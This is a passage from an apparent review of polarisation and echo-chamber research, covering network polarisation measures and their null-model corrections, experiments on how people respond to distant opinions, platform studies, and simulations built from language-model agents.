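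The administrator cannot make the population more polarised than it was at the start, because the conservation law limits P to its initial value. Cutting ties in this model lets agents return to the opinions they already had, so the result depends heavily on those initial opinions. Nobody observed them, so Chitra and Musco estimated the users' current opinions from the sentiment of their posts and ran the model's equation backwards to find the initial ones. Hohmann and colleagues object that social media data show only expressed opinions, and they doubt that people have stable internal opinions on many political issues.

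## How far can the measures be trusted?

A network measure can indicate strong division in a population that has no camps. Suppose 100 agents form a ring, each with a tie to the agent on either side. If the ring is divided into two arcs of 50 agents, 98 ties fall within the arcs and only two run between them. The E–I index is then −0.96 and modularity is 0.48, close to its maximum of 0.5 for two groups, even though the dividing line is arbitrary.

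Partitioning algorithms can make a network look divided when it isn't. They search for the division with the fewest ties between the sides, and every network has one. When agents have only a few ties each, that division can look like a real split even in a random network.

### Eight measures on random networks

Salloum and colleagues tested eight structural measures on random networks without built-in groups: Random Walk Controversy (RWC), betweenness centrality controversy, dipole polarisation, the boundary measure, modularity, the E–I index, and adaptive versions of RWC and the E–I index. RWC uses ten influential agents on each side, while its adaptive version uses a fixed percentage. The adaptive E–I index accounts for differences in the sides' sizes by comparing the share of possible ties that exist within and between them.

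A partitioning algorithm divided each network in two. An unbiased measure should then have returned about zero, but none of the eight did so consistently.

The number of ties per agent affected the scores most. Every measure except RWC in very large networks gave sparse random networks a high score, with modularity reaching about 0.5. Betweenness centrality controversy fell to zero only at about ten ties per agent. The boundary measure reached zero at between five and six ties and then became negative. The Twitter networks in the study averaged about three ties per user.

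Network size affected only RWC. In a small network, ten influential agents per side are a large share of the population, so a random walk usually reaches one before it crosses to the other side. Very unequal numbers of ties raised both versions of RWC, as well as betweenness centrality controversy and dipole polarisation. Unequal camps affected all the measures to some extent, but the two E–I indices changed by only a few percentage points.

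These effects can reverse a comparison. A Twitter network about a British leaders' debate had an RWC of 0.57, and one about a Finnish law on transgender rights had 0.68. When Salloum and colleagues rewired both networks at random, keeping each user's number of ties, the average score fell to 0.27 for the British network and rose to 0.74 for the Finnish one. The Finnish network therefore had the higher original score, even though it was less divided than its rewired versions were on average.

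### Correcting a score with a null model

Salloum and colleagues propose subtracting the score that chance would produce:

1. Divide the observed network into two sides and calculate its score.
2. Rewire the network at random so that each agent keeps its number of ties but not its neighbours. This null model is called the configuration model.
3. Run the partitioning algorithm again on the rewired network and calculate the new score.
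4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (they used 500) and average the results.
5. Subtract this average from the observed score.

Dividing the result by the standard deviation of the random scores gives a standardised version.

The two joined triangles are small enough to check every case. The six agents can be connected in 54 ways without changing how many ties each one has. The best division into two groups of three cuts one tie in six of these networks, two ties in 24 and three ties in the other 24. The average E–I index for these divisions is −0.33. Subtracting it from the observed index of −0.71 gives a corrected index of −0.38, so nearly half of the original score is what the best division of a random network would give. The correction removes the ring's whole score, because random networks with two ties per agent also consist of rings.

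Salloum and colleagues tested the correction on 203 Twitter networks, most of them from the 2019 Finnish election. A researcher read samples of the tweets for signs of polarisation, such as an us-versus-them mentality, and labelled about 47 per cent of the networks as polarised. Before correction, the chance that a polarised network scored higher than an unpolarised one was about 60 to 77 per cent, depending on the measure, compared with a baseline of 50 per cent for random scores. The correction increased the margin over this baseline by 38 to 220 per cent. For the average of all eight measures, the chance rose from 71 to 87 per cent.

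After correction, the choice of measure made little difference, and the simple E–I indices were among the best. The labels are useful because they come from the tweets rather than the network, but they are one researcher's judgment. Networks with "election" in a hashtag were counted as polarised by default, subject to a check of some tweets.

The correction matters for simulations too. If a recommender gives agents more ties, RWC may fall even though their opinions are moving apart.

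### Whether to keep the camps fixed

Preti, Riondato and colleagues (2025), in *DSP*, object that it is unclear whether agents should keep their camps when the network is rewired. If the agents in the sorted triangles keep their camps and only the ties change, the average E–I index is +0.20, because each agent has two possible neighbours in its own camp and three in the other. The corrected index is then −0.91 instead of −0.38.

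Both corrections are valid, but they test different claims. Dividing each random network again shows whether the observed network splits more cleanly than expected by chance. If the agents' opinions are kept instead, the comparison shows whether agents who agree have more ties to each other than chance would produce. A modeller knows every agent's opinion, so the second correction is usually the right one for measuring echo chambers.

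Preti and colleagues also found cases where the correction made scores worse. In a ring whose agents alternate between two opinions, every agent disagrees with both neighbours, so a score should be negative. After correction, several negative scores moved closer to zero or became positive.

They then assigned agents to camps at random, without a partitioning algorithm, in random networks of 10,000 agents. The table shows average scores for networks with three ties per agent, scaled so that 1 is the maximum. The sign of the E–I index is reversed so that higher values mean more separation.

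| Measure | Two equal camps | Camps of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive E–I index | 0 | 0 |
| E–I index | 0 | 0.64 |
| RWC | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Boundary measure | −0.19 | 0.26 |
| Betweenness centrality controversy | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Dipole polarisation | 0.44 | 0.05 |

Modularity and the adaptive E–I index are correct here, so their high scores in Salloum's random networks came from the partitioning. The other measures are themselves biased. RWC is too high because a walk that starts at an influential agent ends there immediately, so it cannot cross to the other group.

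DSP, the measure that Preti and colleagues propose, lets a walk start from any agent. It compares how much of what reaches an agent comes from its own side with how much comes from the other, using weights that keep the average close to zero when agents are assigned to camps at random. On the Finnish Twitter networks, it separated polarised from unpolarised cases about as well as RWC. However, the near-zero average is guaranteed only for random camps, so an algorithm that searches for the best division can still produce a positive score.

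### Small groups and moderate brokers

A measure may work for a whole network but not for a small group within it. *Whose Polarization Is It?* (Stępień, Janik and colleagues, October 2026) audited eight scores: the Esteban–Ray index, assortativity, disagreement, the adaptive E–I index, the distance δ, modularity using opinion groups, modularity using communities found by an algorithm, and a new measure called Network-Weighted Distance (NWD). No score passed every test that applied to it.

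The first of the audit's three tracks scored the majority and minority separately in artificial networks. On five scores, the minority came out as more polarised than a majority built in the same way. The gap was largest for modularity with detected communities, followed by the Esteban–Ray index. The Esteban–Ray gap is weak evidence about the index itself, since the paper attributes it to differences between the opinions the test gave the two groups.

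When the minority was a tenth or a fifth of the majority's size, most measures could not reliably distinguish a divided minority from a random baseline. Only the Esteban–Ray index did so in at least 80 per cent of trials at both sizes. Modularity with detected communities, δ and the adaptive E–I index never reached 80 per cent. δ may have fallen short partly because the baseline was a random network of 500 agents, and δ tends to be larger in larger networks.

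Stępień and colleagues also kept the structure of a 100-agent minority fixed while they varied the size and ties of the majority. When opinions were fixed too, the majority explained at most about 1 per cent of the variation in the minority's score. When opinions came from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, it explained between 5 and 13 per cent for five of the scores. They consider this influence unfair to minorities but acknowledge the opposite view. That view seems stronger, because the minority's opinions had really changed and a measure of opinions should register that. The finding is still a reason not to assume that a change in a group's score began inside the group.

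The second track used eight hand-built networks, each designed to expose a particular weakness. In one, everyone in two dense communities held the same opinion, 0.5, yet modularity with detected communities was about 0.50. Another had two communities at −1 and +1, connected only through moderate brokers at 0 with many ties. Disagreement was too low in this network because a direct tie between opposite extremes adds 4 to the sum, while two ties through a moderate add only 1 each. Assortativity and δ remained high.

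NWD takes three random steps along the ties from each agent and averages the difference between its opinion and the one where the walk ends:

NWD = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_j P³_ij |x_i − x_j|

P³_ij is the probability that a walk starting at agent i is at agent j after three steps. The paper predicted that moderate brokers would make NWD too low. Its text reports that they did, but its results table lists the score as not low, so this weakness remains unconfirmed.

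A more basic problem is that separation lowers NWD, even though NWD is meant to combine extreme opinions with separation. It measures how much opposing opinion agents encounter, and separated agents encounter less. In the six-agent network, NWD is 0.51 when the triangles are sorted into echo chambers and 1.11 when they are mixed. Without the tie joining them, the sorted triangles score 0, the same as a population in complete agreement. A low NWD, like low disagreement, can therefore result from either agreement or separation.

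The third track used real networks. In 13 terms of the US House of Representatives, the minority party scored lower on disagreement, δ and NWD when the majority was larger. The European Parliament showed no clear pattern. The researchers also rewired a network of calls and texts among about 200 students so that more ties linked students with similar parental incomes, while each student kept the same opinions and number of ties. Modularity with detected communities rose sharply, while the scores that use opinions mostly stayed the same. The rise in modularity correctly reflected segregation, but it was not evidence of echo chambers.

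### When the opinions are estimates

A simulation records every opinion exactly, but studies of real platforms usually estimate opinions from what people write, share or follow. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) estimates the political leaning of people who rate fact-checking notes on X. It subtracts the ratings that favour Democrats from those that favour Republicans and divides by the total. Anyone with a single rating therefore scores −1 or +1. If everyone were neutral and rated one note at random, the formula would still split them into two extreme camps. Excluding people with few ratings would reduce this error, but the remaining sample would over-represent the most polarised users, because the study found that they were also the most active.

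Random labelling errors can also hide an echo chamber. If 15 per cent of the labels in two equal camps are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the ties, assortativity falls by about half, for example from 0.71 to 0.35.

Wrongly labelling people with the opinions of those they are connected to can make an echo chamber look stronger than it is. This is a risk in Darwish's study of the Kavanaugh nomination, where both the opinion labels and some of the ties came from retweets. Inferring opinions from the accounts people follow carries the same risk. *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news* (2026) estimates each page's politics from the news links it shares. The estimates matched labels assigned by hand for 15 of 18 media outlets, but the paper treats them as descriptions of what a page usually shares, not as independent evidence of its political position.

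Survey answers give the order of opinions but not the distances between them. Carpentras and Quayle (2022), in *The psychometric house-of-mirrors*, built two scales of trust in science from the same survey of more than 140,000 people. A score of 10 on one corresponded to about 7 on the other. Such differences can change a model's predictions. If a modeller codes "disagree", "neutral" and "agree" as 0, 0.5 and 1, and groups influence each other only when their opinions are within ε = 0.45 of each other, no group influences another. If "neutral" is coded as 0.4 instead, it is close enough to "disagree" for the two groups to merge.

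### Why studies disagree about echo chambers

*A systematic review of echo chamber research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 129 studies of echo chambers and filter bubbles. Their findings conflict on whether either exists, partly because the studies define and measure them differently. Studies that defined echo chambers by homophily and measured them with data from online networks usually found them. Those that looked at the content people encounter across all their media, often through surveys, usually did not.

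An earlier review of 55 studies, *Echo Chambers on Social Media*, found an even sharper division. Every study with clear evidence of echo chambers used records of online behaviour, and every study that found no evidence used people's own reports.

Studies of retweet networks and studies based on self-reports can both be right. Someone may retweet only one party's supporters but also watch television news and talk to colleagues who vote for the other party. The retweet network would contain an echo chamber, even though the person regularly hears opposing views. Self-reports can also be wrong, because people may forget or misjudge what they have seen.

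Counting the studies for and against would not settle the matter, because they answer different questions. Hartmann and colleagues also point to regional and platform-specific biases in the research, so the count would depend on which countries and platforms researchers chose to study.

### A procedure for modellers

1. Define polarisation and echo chambers before running the model, and use the agents' actual opinions to identify camps.
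2. Pair a measure of dispersion with one of grouping, such as the standard deviation with the effective number of opinions. Add the share of agents on each side of neutral if the scale has a neutral point.
3. For echo chambers, add assortativity or the adaptive E–I index, calculated from opinion groups. If the distance between camps matters and the network is connected, add δ.
4. Rewire the final network several hundred times, keeping each agent's opinion and number of ties. If an algorithm has to find the camps, run it again on every rewired network.
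5. Build test networks with camps of known size and check that the measures detect them, especially if one camp is small. *Linking Scalar-Intensity Language to Structural Polarization* (2026) did this for networks with friendly and hostile ties before turning to real data, and found that camps were easier to recover in denser networks.
6. Report the original score next to the average and spread of the random scores, together with the number of agents, the ties per agent and the sizes of the camps. For a minority, also report the size and density of the majority around it.
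7. When comparing a simulation with platform data, estimate the simulated agents' opinions in the same way as those of the real users, so that both sets of scores contain similar errors.

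## Do people and platforms behave as the models say?

Researchers can test an update rule directly with experiments, and can test the large-scale patterns it produces with surveys and platform data. Starnini and colleagues use "calibration" for experiments that estimate a model's parameters and "validation" for tests of the large-scale patterns.

### How people respond to distant opinions

Bounded-confidence and repulsion models both assume that people do not move toward opinions very far from their own. Takács, Flache and Mäs tested this assumption in two experiments, reported in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*.

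In the first, 89 students at the University of Groningen gave their opinions on 31 issues, on a scale of 0 to 100. They then saw one other person's opinion on one issue, rated how much they would probably like that person, and gave their own opinion again. Each student did this seven to nine times, always with a new issue and a new person. The further away the other opinion was, the further students moved towards it. On the fitted curve, a student 40 points away from the other opinion moved about 8 points towards it, and a student 80 points away moved about 17.

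The second experiment paired 100 students in real time and tried to make some partners unlikeable. The computer told participants when their partner had betrayed them in a game, sent them a stigmatising message or studied a different subject. Participants moved away from their partner's opinion in 9 per cent of exchanges with these partners and 7 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. In both conditions, 58 per cent of exchanges led to no immediate change. But the manipulation lowered the average liking score only from 60 to 57 out of 100, which is still above neutral. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about people who dislike each other.

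These results count against both repulsion and a sharp confidence bound, although part of the movement may be a statistical effect. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, whatever they have seen in between. Most other people's opinions are also milder than the first answer, so this shift looks like influence. The experiments could not measure the effect because they had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing anyone else's opinion.

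Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, looked for repulsion where they thought it most likely, among Dutch Facebook users with an interest in politics. In their first study, 199 people read short texts about development aid and tax deals with multinationals. Let d be the distance between a reader's opinion and the text's position, as a share of the scale. The model is

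shift towards the text = (α − βd) d

Here α is the text's persuasiveness, and β is how quickly its influence weakens with distance. If β is 0, readers always move the same fraction of the way towards the text's position, as in plain averaging. If β is larger than α, readers who are far enough away move further from it.

The estimates were about 0.21 for α and 0.26 for β, so repulsion begins at a distance of about 80 per cent of the scale. Repulsion is also weak, since a reader at the greatest possible distance would move away by about 5 per cent of the scale, while attraction peaks at about 4 per cent. Even this weak repulsion is uncertain, because a version of the model without β predicted the responses just as well.

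Starnini and colleagues summarise the finding as repulsion that occurs only when strong disagreement and ideological difference combine, but the estimate of 80 per cent comes from disagreement alone. The second study, with 272 people, did measure ideological difference, by asking readers to guess the politics of a post's author. Ideological difference had no clear effect, and people who read a post changed their opinions no more than a control group that read nothing.

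A threshold of 80 per cent would rarely matter in a model. In the single-threshold model, about 53 per cent is already enough to keep a large, evenly spread population from splitting.

Repulsion may depend more on the situation than on the distance between opinions. Keijzer and colleagues note that studies of political topics with strong party loyalties find repulsion fairly often, while studies of more trivial topics do not. The wording of an argument also mattered in their own first study. According to the fitted model, strongly right-wing readers moved away from texts that appealed to fairness and the avoidance of harm, even if they had nearly agreed with them beforehand. A week later, the wording no longer made a clear difference.

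### Confidence and closeness

Chacoma and Zanette (2015), in *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, asked 85 students in Argentina 20 factual questions with numerical answers. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 5. They then saw another answer, presented as an earlier participant's answer or a group average, and could revise their own.

| Response | After one person's answer | After a group's average |
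|---|---|---|
| Kept own answer | 61% | 53% |
| Compromised | 25% | 38% |
| Adopted the other answer | 14% | 9% |

When participants saw one other person's answer, their response depended on the difference in confidence between the two people and hardly at all on the distance between their answers. In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues, 2013), distance and confidence together separated the three responses clearly enough to draw an "influence map". In the later data, the responses overlapped too much to draw such a map.

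This is evidence against a fixed confidence bound, but it is consistent with interpreting ε as a person's uncertainty, since less certain people were more open to influence. Results from factual questions may also not apply to politics. Someone who learns that another person's estimate is ten times their own has reason to doubt their own answer, whereas a distant political opinion may only show that the other person has different values.

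The table also shows how an average can mislead. People who saw one person's answer closed about 29 per cent of the gap on average, but most of them did not move at all, and those who compromised closed about 60 per cent. A model in which everyone closes 29 per cent of the gap would match the average but describe few of the individuals.

Closeness to the other person may also matter. In *Reducing opinion polarization*, Balietti, Getoor and colleagues (2021) had 1,068 Americans each read a real person's essay about whether the government should redistribute wealth. Readers first saw a profile listing what they had in common with the author, such as hobbies or a favourite music artist. The researchers randomly varied how much reader and author had in common and whether they agreed about redistribution.

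Readers with strong views became more moderate after reading an essay from the other side and more extreme after reading one from their own. The moderation contradicts repulsion and is hard to reconcile with a narrow confidence bound. Reinforcement and argument exchange predict the shift towards more extreme views.

The closer readers felt to the author, the more likely their views were to converge. The probability rose from about 22 per cent among readers who did not feel close at all to about 41 per cent among those who felt very close, an increase of 86 per cent. Starnini and colleagues take this as support for bounded confidence. It could support a bound on social distance, but that is different from a bound on distance of opinion. The causal direction is also unclear, because the researchers randomised shared interests and not the feeling of closeness. Readers felt less close to an author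 after reading an essay they disagreed with, so agreement may increase closeness as well as result from it.

### What surveys look like

Most of the models end in consensus, separate clusters or two extreme camps. *Decomposing attitude distributions to characterize attitude polarization in Europe* (Gestefeld, Lorenz and colleagues, 2022) compared 4,155 distributions of opinion from the European Social Survey, all on scales from 0 to 10. They cover 33 countries between 2002 and 2018, and subjects such as immigration, trust and left–right position.

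The typical distribution had more than two peaks and as many as five: one in the centre, one at each end, and one between the centre and each end. Basic bounded-confidence models can produce five clusters but leave the ends of the scale empty, while models with repulsion fill the ends but usually not the positions between them and the centre. Some peaks may come from how people use the scale, for example by choosing 5 when they have no opinion, so a model of influence need not explain all of them.

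None of the 4,155 survey distributions came close to a uniform spread or two clearly separated groups, so most measures of polarisation correlated strongly with the average distance between the opinions of two randomly chosen people. The disagreements between measures described earlier therefore matter more for simulated populations, which often reach such states, than for these surveys.

Starnini and colleagues add that opinion distributions are stable, varying less from year to year than between countries or topics. Yet surveys that follow the same people find that individuals often change their answers. In a noise-free bounded-confidence model, by contrast, the distribution is stable only because every agent has stopped changing its opinion. A realistic model needs agents whose opinions keep changing in ways that roughly cancel out.

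Some divisions have nevertheless grown. According to Starnini and colleagues, a 2025 analysis of American election surveys by Ojer and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans moved further apart on key issues over 30 years, while opinions within each party became more varied. Reinforcement or repulsion could explain the growing distance, but neither, in its basic form, would make opinions within a party more varied. Dislike of the other side has also increased in the United States and some other countries, but not everywhere, so a rule that applies equally to all people cannot be the whole explanation.

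### Which platforms have echo chambers

Cinelli and colleagues (2021) compared several platforms by estimating each user's opinion on a topic and, separately, the opinions of the accounts the user interacts with. They then looked for the neighbour correlation described earlier. Starnini and colleagues report that Facebook and Twitter tended to have echo chambers on topics including vaccines on Facebook and abortion on Twitter, while Reddit did not. Another study of Reddit found that supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton in 2016 interacted more with the other side than with their own.

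In the adaptive models, echo chambers depend on agents choosing whom to follow, which may explain the difference. Reddit users mostly subscribe to topics instead of individuals, so they have less opportunity to sort themselves this way. But the platforms also differ in their users and the topics they discuss, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

Behaviour varies by topic even within one platform. On Twitter, people retweeted posts about elections across political lines less often than posts about sport or entertainment. Starnini and colleagues warn that research has concentrated on controversial topics and very active users, which leads researchers to overestimate polarisation somewhat.

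Platform data and surveys may also disagree because what people endorse in public differs from what they privately know about others' opinions, as *Biased perceptions of public opinion don't define echo chambers* (2025) suggests based on a British survey.

Some direct evidence supports the kind of rewiring the models assume. After the 2019 EAT-Lancet report on diet, for example, some Twitter users in a moderate community began to retweet a pro-meat community instead. But people may prefer ties to others whose views are either similar to their own or more extreme, a tendency that Goldenberg and colleagues (2022) identified and called acrophily. In a model, acrophily would give extreme agents more influence than ordinary homophily does.

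### What happens when researchers change what people hear

If echo chambers sustain polarisation, weakening them should reduce it. The largest test took place on Facebook around the 2020 US presidential election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers reduced how much participants saw from politically like-minded sources between 24 September and 23 December. The study surveyed its 23,377 participants before and during the change. Starnini and colleagues report that the change did not make political attitudes less polarised or extreme. A related experiment that removed reshared posts from people's feeds also found no effect on polarised opinions.

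These results are strong evidence that a few months of a different feed do not noticeably change an adult's politics during an election campaign, but weaker evidence about the models' predictions for a whole platform. The experiments changed only the participants' feeds, while nearly everyone else on Facebook kept their usual feed. In the models, a change of feed also affects other people's opinions, which in turn affect what everyone hears. Meta was also using special measures against misinformation at the time, so even the usual feed was somewhat unusual for Facebook.

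Showing people opposing views can backfire. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) paid Democrats and Republicans to follow Twitter bots that retweeted politicians and opinion leaders from the other side. Starnini and colleagues report that conservatives' positions became more extreme. This looks like repulsion, but repulsion does not seem to be the usual response to opposing views. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* found "scarce boomerang effects", according to its full title.

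The source of the message may explain why the bots and the essays about redistribution had opposite effects. Balietti and colleagues suggest that people may find an essay by an ordinary person more credible and less threatening than professional content. A politician's message may also remind readers which party they belong to. In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, polarised discussions on an artificial social network made the 122 participants more aware of group identity. Takács and colleagues deliberately avoided any mention of groups in their experiments, which may be one reason they found no repulsion.

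Experiments with conversation have had more encouraging results. Hobolt and colleagues (2024) recruited people from a representative British sample to discuss immigration policy by video, in groups that were either politically like-minded or mixed. According to Starnini and colleagues, opinions became more extreme and dislike of the other side grew in the like-minded groups, while that dislike fell in the mixed groups.

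*Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* reports a similar benefit, though a smaller one when the participants disagreed. It suggests that people overestimate how extreme their opponents are and that conversation can correct this. The standard models leave out this process because their agents always perceive each other's opinions accurately.

### Why a matching pattern does not identify its cause

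Several rules can produce the same two camps in a simulation, and more than one model can fit real voting data. The voter model reproduces how vote shares varied between US counties in presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. Braha and de Aguiar explain similar data as a combination of outside influence and contagion between peers. The vote shares alone give little reason to prefer either explanation.

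Group experiments can have the same problem. Argument exchange and reinforcement both predict that like-minded people will become more extreme after a discussion, as Hobolt's participants did. To tell the two mechanisms apart, researchers have to control whether people exchange arguments or only opinions, as in the Mäs–Flache experiment.

The null result on Facebook fits bounded confidence if the two camps are too far apart to influence each other. It would also follow if feeds influence people too slowly for a change to show in three months, or if people get their politics mainly from elsewhere.

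Data on individuals can rule out some of these explanations. Suppose two surveys, a year apart, both find half a population at 3 on an opinion scale and half at 7. Nobody may have changed their mind, as in a bounded-confidence model that has settled, or a fifth of each camp may have moved to the other, as random copying would allow. Surveys that question different people each time would give the same result in both cases, but a panel survey, which questions the same people twice, can distinguish them.

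In *Calibrating an Opinion Dynamics Model to Empirical Opinion Distributions and Transitions*, Gestefeld and Lorenz (2023) point out that researchers often check only whether a model can produce a phenomenon such as polarisation, without comparing its output with real distributions of opinion. They use data on both opinion distributions and opinion transitions.

Other researchers measure a single opinion update directly. *Deriving An Opinion Dynamics Model From Experimental Data* builds its rule from people's answers before and after a social interaction. *Predicting Polarization Using Personality Traits* describes a survey experiment with 1,804 people in Germany that mimics one step of a simulation. Participants answered questions about traits such as empathy and tolerance of ambiguity, then engaged with content that opposed their views. A modeller can use such data to give agents different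 rules according to their traits.

Calibrating a model with data from real people can reverse its predictions. Keijzer and colleagues simulated 50 agents who each heard only the agents with the most similar opinions. When moderate disagreement was enough to trigger repulsion, letting agents hear a wider range of opinions split the population into two extreme camps. The researchers then replaced the assumed response to other opinions with one estimated from Facebook users. In 10,000 runs of this version, hearing a wider range of opinions reduced polarisation, because repulsion was too rare to outweigh attraction.

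That conclusion still depends on assumptions the experiment could not test. The agents' opinions were evenly spread at the start, and all agents spoke equally often, whereas people with extreme views tend to speak more. Each response was drawn at random, independently of the agent's earlier responses, so no agent was consistently stubborn. The estimates came from the first study, in which people read texts written by the researchers, but the second study found little or no response to posts by other participants.

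Panel surveys could show how opinions change over longer periods, but they rarely record whom respondents talk to, so a researcher can see that someone moved from 3 to 7 on an opinion scale but not whether they moved towards or away from the views of the people they heard.

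## Do populations of language models form echo chambers?

In the classical models, the modeller writes the rule by which opinions change. With language-model agents, the modeller writes a prompt, and a large language model produces both what an agent says and how it reacts to others. This adds features missing from the equations, such as arguments, personality and tone. It also makes the cause of a result harder to find, because there is no explicit update rule to examine.

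### How the simulations are built

One language model usually plays all the agents. The model does not change during a run, so everything that distinguishes one agent from another, including its memories, has to be in its prompt.

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design with most of the usual parts. Each prompt starts with a persona, which gives the agent's name, age, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation and political leaning. It also states the agent's initial opinion, at one of five levels from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). At each step, two random agents meet. One writes a tweet about the topic, and the other reads it and describes its reaction. A separate language model then converts that reaction into a number on the five-level scale. Each agent remembers the exchange, either by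 adding to a list of everything it has written and read or by revising a short summary.

Later designs replace the random pairs with a network or a feed, and some let agents follow and unfollow each other. They also differ in how they turn text into numbers, which can limit how opinions change. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), neighbours debate a statement, and a key word in the reply shows whether an agent accepts, rejects or ignores the other's argument. On a scale from 0 to 6, accepting moves the agent one step towards the other's opinion, rejecting moves it one step away, and ignoring leaves it in place. An agent at 2 that hears an opponent at 5 can therefore only end at 1, 2 or 3, however good the argument was. Two agents with the same opinion do not change, so they cannot make each other more extreme.

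### Agreement by default

Chuang and colleagues ran ten GPT-3.5 agents for 100 steps. They used 15 topics with known answers, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy or whether the sky is blue on a sunny day, and included a true and a false version of each. In some runs, the researchers also instructed agents to favour information that supported their beliefs (weak confirmation bias) or to "completely dismiss information that contradicts your beliefs" (strong confirmation bias).

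The agents began evenly spread over the five levels, with an average opinion of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49. An even split between the two extremes would give a standard deviation of 2.11. The table shows the final values for agents that kept a full list of events.

| Confirmation bias | False claim: average | False claim: standard deviation | True claim: average | True claim: standard deviation |
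|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.33 | 0.60 | +0.52 | 0.66 |
| Weak | −0.96 | 0.87 | +0.56 | 0.95 |
| Strong | −0.90 | 1.24 | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Without the instruction, agents moved towards agreement and mostly rejected false claims, even if their personas had started out believing them. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to a built-in bias towards accurate information, but that bias alone would not explain why agents rejected false claims more firmly than they accepted true ones.

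When agents were instructed to show strong confirmation bias, their opinions stayed apart, which the paper describes as fragmentation in line with the classical models. But the final standard deviation of opinions was close to its starting value for true claims and below it for false ones. The largest increase, to 1.65, occurred with true claims and summarised memories. The instruction mainly preserved differences that the researchers had assigned, much as a very narrow confidence bound would.

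Questions with a known answer are also a poor test of political disagreement. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses topics that people debate and analyses the exchanges as a form of DeGroot averaging.

### Hearing similar opinions

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Echo Chambers*, placed 50 GPT-4o-mini agents in a network for 30 simulated days. They compared small-world networks (tight groups with short paths between them), scale-free networks (a few agents with many ties) and random ones. Agents held opinions on a scale from −2 to 2 and heard only neighbours whose opinions were within 2 points of their own. Each evening, they summarised the day's conversations, updated a long-term memory and stated a new opinion in words and as a number.

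That exposure rule corresponds to a confidence bound of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which usually produces one large camp in the classical Deffuant–Weisbuch model. In that model, every exchange that changes an opinion also lowers the variance of opinions. The variance rose among Wang's agents, so they were doing something other than compromising.

Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, rebuilt the experiment with the same model and averaged five runs per condition. The table compares the changes from the start to the end of the runs.

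| Network | Version | Variance | Disagreement between neighbours | Neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | Original | +0.58 | −0.19 | +0.40 |
| Small-world | Reproduction | +0.52 | +0.02 | +0.30 |
| Scale-free | Original | +0.58 | −0.47 | +0.67 |
| Scale-free | Reproduction | +0.59 | −0.36 | +0.58 |
| Random | Original | +0.94 | +0.16 | +0.49 |
| Random | Reproduction | +0.46 | +0.05 | +0.35 |

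Wang and colleagues conclude that small-world and scale-free networks lead to severe echo chambers and random networks do not. These figures give little support for that contrast. In the original results, neighbour correlation rose more on the random network than on the small-world one, and in the reproduction the results for the two networks are hard to distinguish. Only the conclusion about scale-free networks is well supported on all three measures.

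The reproduction also varied whom agents heard on the scale-free network. The maximum possible variance is 4.

| Exposure | Final variance | Final neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 2.13 | −0.20 |
| Similar opinions | 2.72 | 0.38 |
| Random neighbours | 2.43 | 0.45 |
| Opposing opinions | 1.80 | 0.41 |

Random exposure produced about half the increase in variance, so the preference for similar opinions cannot be the whole cause. Hearing opponents made the population less polarised, which suggests that these agents moved towards opposing opinions more than away from them. The neighbour correlation rose by a similar amount under all three rules. This is not very surprising, because even plain averaging makes neighbours alike long before the whole network agrees.

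Some of the polarisation came from how the agents remembered their own opinions. Sarangi and colleagues moved the simulation to a Twitter-like platform where agents could post, repost, reply and like. With the original memory system, the variance reached 2.99. Wang's prompts give agents their previous opinion before each update. Without this reminder, the final variance fell to 2.70 and opinions moved more than twice as much from step to step. With a simpler memory as well, the variance fell to 2.39. Together, the two changes removed about 70 per cent of the increase in variance and about half of the increase in neighbour correlation.

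Changing the language model changed the pattern. With Qwen3.5-4B and the original memory system, variance rose to 2.61 but neighbour correlation stayed slightly negative, so opinions moved apart without forming echo chambers. In *MTOS*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran Wang's framework on an older Qwen model and found that variance fell by 1.57 while neighbour correlation rose by 0.60, so opinions were converging. Their settings may also have differed in other ways, so the model is not necessarily the only cause of the difference.

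Zuo and colleagues nevertheless describe this run as a strengthening echo chamber. Their "echo chamber index" is the average similarity between neighbours, which is highest when the whole population agrees.

### Choosing whom to hear

Gu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Driven Agents for Simulating Echo Chamber Formation*, let the language model influence the network as well. At each step, a random user sees a few posts and writes a new one. The model then judges how compatible the user is with others, based on their recent posts. Low compatibility makes one user more likely to unfollow the other, and high compatibility makes a new tie more likely. The researchers, not the model, chose this preference for ties between similar users.

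Gu and colleagues ran simulations about COVID-19 vaccines in which ChatGPT agents split into opposing clusters, while Gemini agents tended to agree on a positive view. The researchers suggest that Gemini's training may have made it more favourable to vaccines. Their simulations on real Twitter networks ended with about as much segregation as the original data, but those networks already contained communities, so the agents did not have to create them.

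In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) had thousands of ChatGPT agents discuss party allegiance, gun control or an abortion ban. The agents had no persona beyond a starting opinion. In each round, an agent wrote reasons for its opinion, chose to contact either someone it already knew or a random stranger, and wrote a message to persuade them. The researchers did not instruct agents to prefer others similar to themselves.

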